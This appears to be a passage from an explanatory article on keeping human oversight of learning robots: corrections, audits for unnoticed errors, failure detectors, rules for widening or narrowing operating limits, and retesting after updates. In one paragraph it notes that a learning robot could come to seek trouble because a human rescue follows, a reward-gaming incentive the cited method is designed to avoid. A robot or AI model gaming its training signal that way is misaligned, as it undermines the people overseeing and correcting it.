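Imitating corrections was nearly enough for the shop tasks but helped much less with the long ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people correct inconsistently and show the robot only a small part of what can happen. More than half of the new method's overall gain came from old data, including failed attempts, before the robots collected anything new. The scores for long tasks include credit for each completed step, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that the robots finished 91% of their attempts.

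*π\*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. In each of two rounds, it made 600 attempts by itself and 360 with human interventions. Its output per hour fell after the first round but was twice the original level after the second. But corrections are not always necessary. In another test, after two rounds of 600 attempts with no human interventions, a robot folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time.

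The paper treats corrections as a way to fix large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts do it unevenly. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot hand jump and then perform worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations by the same kind of user. People also sometimes corrected towards a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp from the right.

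Their method therefore treats a correction as a hint. The software gets a small bonus for actions like the person's, but the bonus does not count towards the value of actions before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to get into trouble because a rescue follows. The method succeeded in 50% of attempts to put a bottle into a backpack pocket, compared with 0% for a method that imitated corrections more directly, and in 70% of attempts to pour coffee beans, compared with 30%. The bottle result is convincing because each method had 30 attempts, but the pouring result could easily be chance because each had only 10.

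Robots can also learn more from the same amount of supervision if people start them from the positions where they fail most often. In an example from *Mulligan*, a robot succeeded in 86% of attempts, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. Fifty attempts from that quarter would produce about 27 failures to learn from, compared with about 7 if the attempts were spread evenly across all positions.

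The Mulligan team spent part of each round on starting positions where the robot had just failed and the rest on those it had tried least. When a correction showed only how to recover, the operator also demonstrated the whole task again from the same starting position. On three real tasks, final success rates were 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger. Some of that gain may come from the learning method, which also differed.

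Several groups are trying to reduce the human effort involved. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% less human intervention and 8.6% higher average success than an established method on five real tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that improved a shared program without extra human examples of the right action.

### Errors that never reach the training data

Corrections come only from errors that somebody noticed. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and refers 300 to people. If it gets 0.5% of the other 9,700 wrong and nobody notices, about 48 errors never reach the training data. Retraining may make the machine better at the kinds of cases it already refers to people without correcting these errors.

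A random audit of 5% of the 9,700 cases would check 485 of them and find two or three of the 48 errors. That is enough to show that silent failures exist, but not to show every kind. If the errors were of six kinds, with eight of each, the audit would have only a 34% chance of including an error of a given kind.

The few errors an audit finds also need extra weight in training. Suppose 100 of the 300 referred cases were real errors. Silent failures would then make up about a third of all errors but only about 2% of the errors in the training data. Counting each audited error 20 times would correct the proportions on average, but the model would still have only two or three examples to learn from.

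When the audit finds an error, it helps to look for similar ones. If the error involved a crushed box of tea, staff can check other lightweight boxes from that week. They should keep the results of these extra checks separate from the random sample.

### Detecting unfamiliar failures

An automatic detector could reduce the number of silent failures. Some look easy to catch, like one in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), where a robot failed to grasp a bowl but still moved its empty gripper to the plate. Detecting a kind of failure that was absent from the training data is a harder test.

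The most impressive figures come from tests on the kinds of failure seen in training. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm carry boxes on a flat tray at top speed and predicted when a box would slide off. The warning had to come early enough for an emergency stop to save the box, so the researchers replayed failed runs and stopped the arm at different moments to find the latest stop that worked. On the real robot, recall was 98.5% and precision was 94.4%, but training and testing used the same five types of box and only one kind of failure.

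*Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) compares images from warehouse and assembly robots with a database of known failures. Adding the database made an ordinary vision-language model about 25 percentage points more accurate, but the test images showed situations that were already in the database. Staff can add a new failure as a few pictures, without retraining the model. *FailureGen* (2026) describes artificial recordings of failures, which helped one detector find 96.7% of the failures in real recordings it had not been trained on. The artificial failures matched the tasks in the test, so the method fills gaps that engineers already know about.

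Zeng and colleagues used 4,545 real failures to train an AI supervisor, which improved robots' success by 22.2% on average. At least 95% of those failures happened while people were steering the robot, so they may differ from the mistakes robots make alone.

Other detectors learn only from successful runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks how objects move relative to one another and reports better results than image-based detectors on six tasks. *RAFAIL* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. If RAFAIL's detector classifies successes and failures equally accurately, and 10 of 1,000 runs fail, it would catch about 7 failures and raise about 263 false alarms.

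False alarms are common because an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily a failure. *EqC* (2026) points out that a capable robot may handle a new scene well, while many failures happen in ordinary scenes because something slips. In Shangguan and colleagues' tests, the detectors trained without examples of failure flagged nearly every run.

Current detectors can catch some failures of a kind missing from their training data, but not reliably enough to replace the audit. A site can measure how well its own detector does this by leaving one kind of failure out of the training data at a time. For example, it could train the detector on drops and double picks, then test it on crushed boxes.

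### Widening the limits

The conditions for widening a limit should be in writing before anyone sees the results. Suppose a robot may handle items of up to 5 kg and the site wants to raise the limit to 8 kg. It could require all of the following:

- 300 attempts with items between 5 and 8 kg, on several days and robots, without damage
- a new calculation of stopping distances and gripping force
- no unexplained serious failure in the past three months
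- enough reviewers for the extra referrals

By the 3/n rule, 300 independent attempts without damage would show a damage rate below 1%. If 1% is too high, the site should run a longer test. Changing one limit at a time is also safer, because if damage rises after both weight and speed increase, nobody will know which change to reverse. The robot can then start with a small share of the heavier items, as in any staged release.

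Someone who is not responsible for output should have the authority to refuse a wider limit. That person should not have to prove that the change is dangerous, since the evidence is weakest for conditions the machine has never worked in. The people who want the change should have to show that it is safe enough. A refusal should give a reason and, if possible, say what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise the team may keep asking until someone agrees.

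### Testing after every change

A new model or gripper needs a fresh test even if the limits stay the same. The box-assembling robot in *π\*0.6* became slower after its first round of retraining. A site that assumed more data would help might have installed that version everywhere. When 96 robots share a model, one bad update can affect all of them.

The Mulligan team tested each version from 50 new starting positions, ran the methods being compared in mixed order and hid their names from the operator. New test cases matter because a team that keeps using the same ones gradually adjusts the machine to them. A site should also keep a fixed set of past failures to check that old errors have not returned.

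This rule conflicts with continuous learning. In Wang and colleagues' system, the robots received an updated model every 50 training steps, far too often to test each version properly. A site can instead let a copy of the model learn in the background and install a new version only after it passes testing.

The failure detector also needs a new test. *Foresight* (2026) gives the example of robots that had to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. After missing the lion, some failed, but a better one picked up the banana and then went back for the lion. A detector trained only on the weaker robots might classify that recovery as a failure.

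### Narrowing the limits

After a serious failure, the site should narrow the limits first and investigate afterwards. The table gives some reasonable defaults.

| Event | Immediate change | Before anyone reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or near miss | Stop every machine of the same version | Find the cause, repeat the safety tests and get new approval |
| Serious damage to one kind of item | Exclude that kind | Fix the cause and pass a fresh test with those items |
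| Error rate above the control limit | Return to the last share of work with normal results | Explain the rise and return to normal audit results |
| More referrals than people can review | Give the machine less work | Add reviewers or reduce the number of doubtful cases |

Any worker should be able to trigger the first two changes, and a mistaken restriction should not count against them. Restrictions usually cost little. For example, if 100 of 10,000 daily items are glass and people handle them for $1.50 each instead of $0.25, excluding glass from automated handling costs an extra $125 a day.

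Software can tighten some limits automatically. Shangguan and colleagues made their robot slow down as the estimated risk of dropping the box rose. In one case, a run planned to take 1.2 seconds would have failed after 0.86 seconds. By slowing down partway, the robot finished safely in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. Letting software make this adjustment is safe if it can only choose speeds below a maximum it cannot change.

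### Whether people should keep checking

The best argument for keeping people permanently is that the work keeps changing. Plus One Robotics mentions packages that change size and colour before Christmas, paper tangled around parcels, and rubbish from broken packaging. People have to handle each new problem until the next model update. Some problems are also so rare that a robot may work for days without encountering one, which leaves few examples to learn from.

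The company sells remote assistance, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It reports that people intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or 1.5%, which supports the claim that help was still necessary in 2023. The savings are less clear. The company estimates that 300,000 interventions cost $15 million if local staff handle them and $750,000 if remote staff do, a difference of $47.50 each. At that rate, 3.8 million interventions would save about $180 million, but the company reports saving nearly $5 million.

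Some checks are not worth keeping. A check that no longer catches errors costs money, delays work, and can make others less careful because they assume somebody is looking. If a check costs $0.50 per item and finds one error in 5,000 items, each error found costs $2,500. If the errors are misplaced books, that money would be better spent on a random audit or on fixing the cause.

Before removing a check, the site should use planted faults to find out whether the machine has improved or the checkers have stopped noticing errors. If people catch 90% of planted faults and find no real ones in 3,000 items, the true error rate is probably below about 0.11%. If they miss most of the planted faults, the site needs to repair the check before deciding whether to remove it. If it decides to remove the check, it can do so gradually, for example by inspecting a random half of the items, and keep a small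 audit permanently.

A clean record is much weaker evidence when one error could be disastrous. If an error would cost $1 million and a $0.50 check catches 90% of errors, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about one in 1.8 million. Showing that the chance is lower would take about 6 million checks without finding an error. The site should keep such a check unless it can make the error physically impossible or much less harmful.
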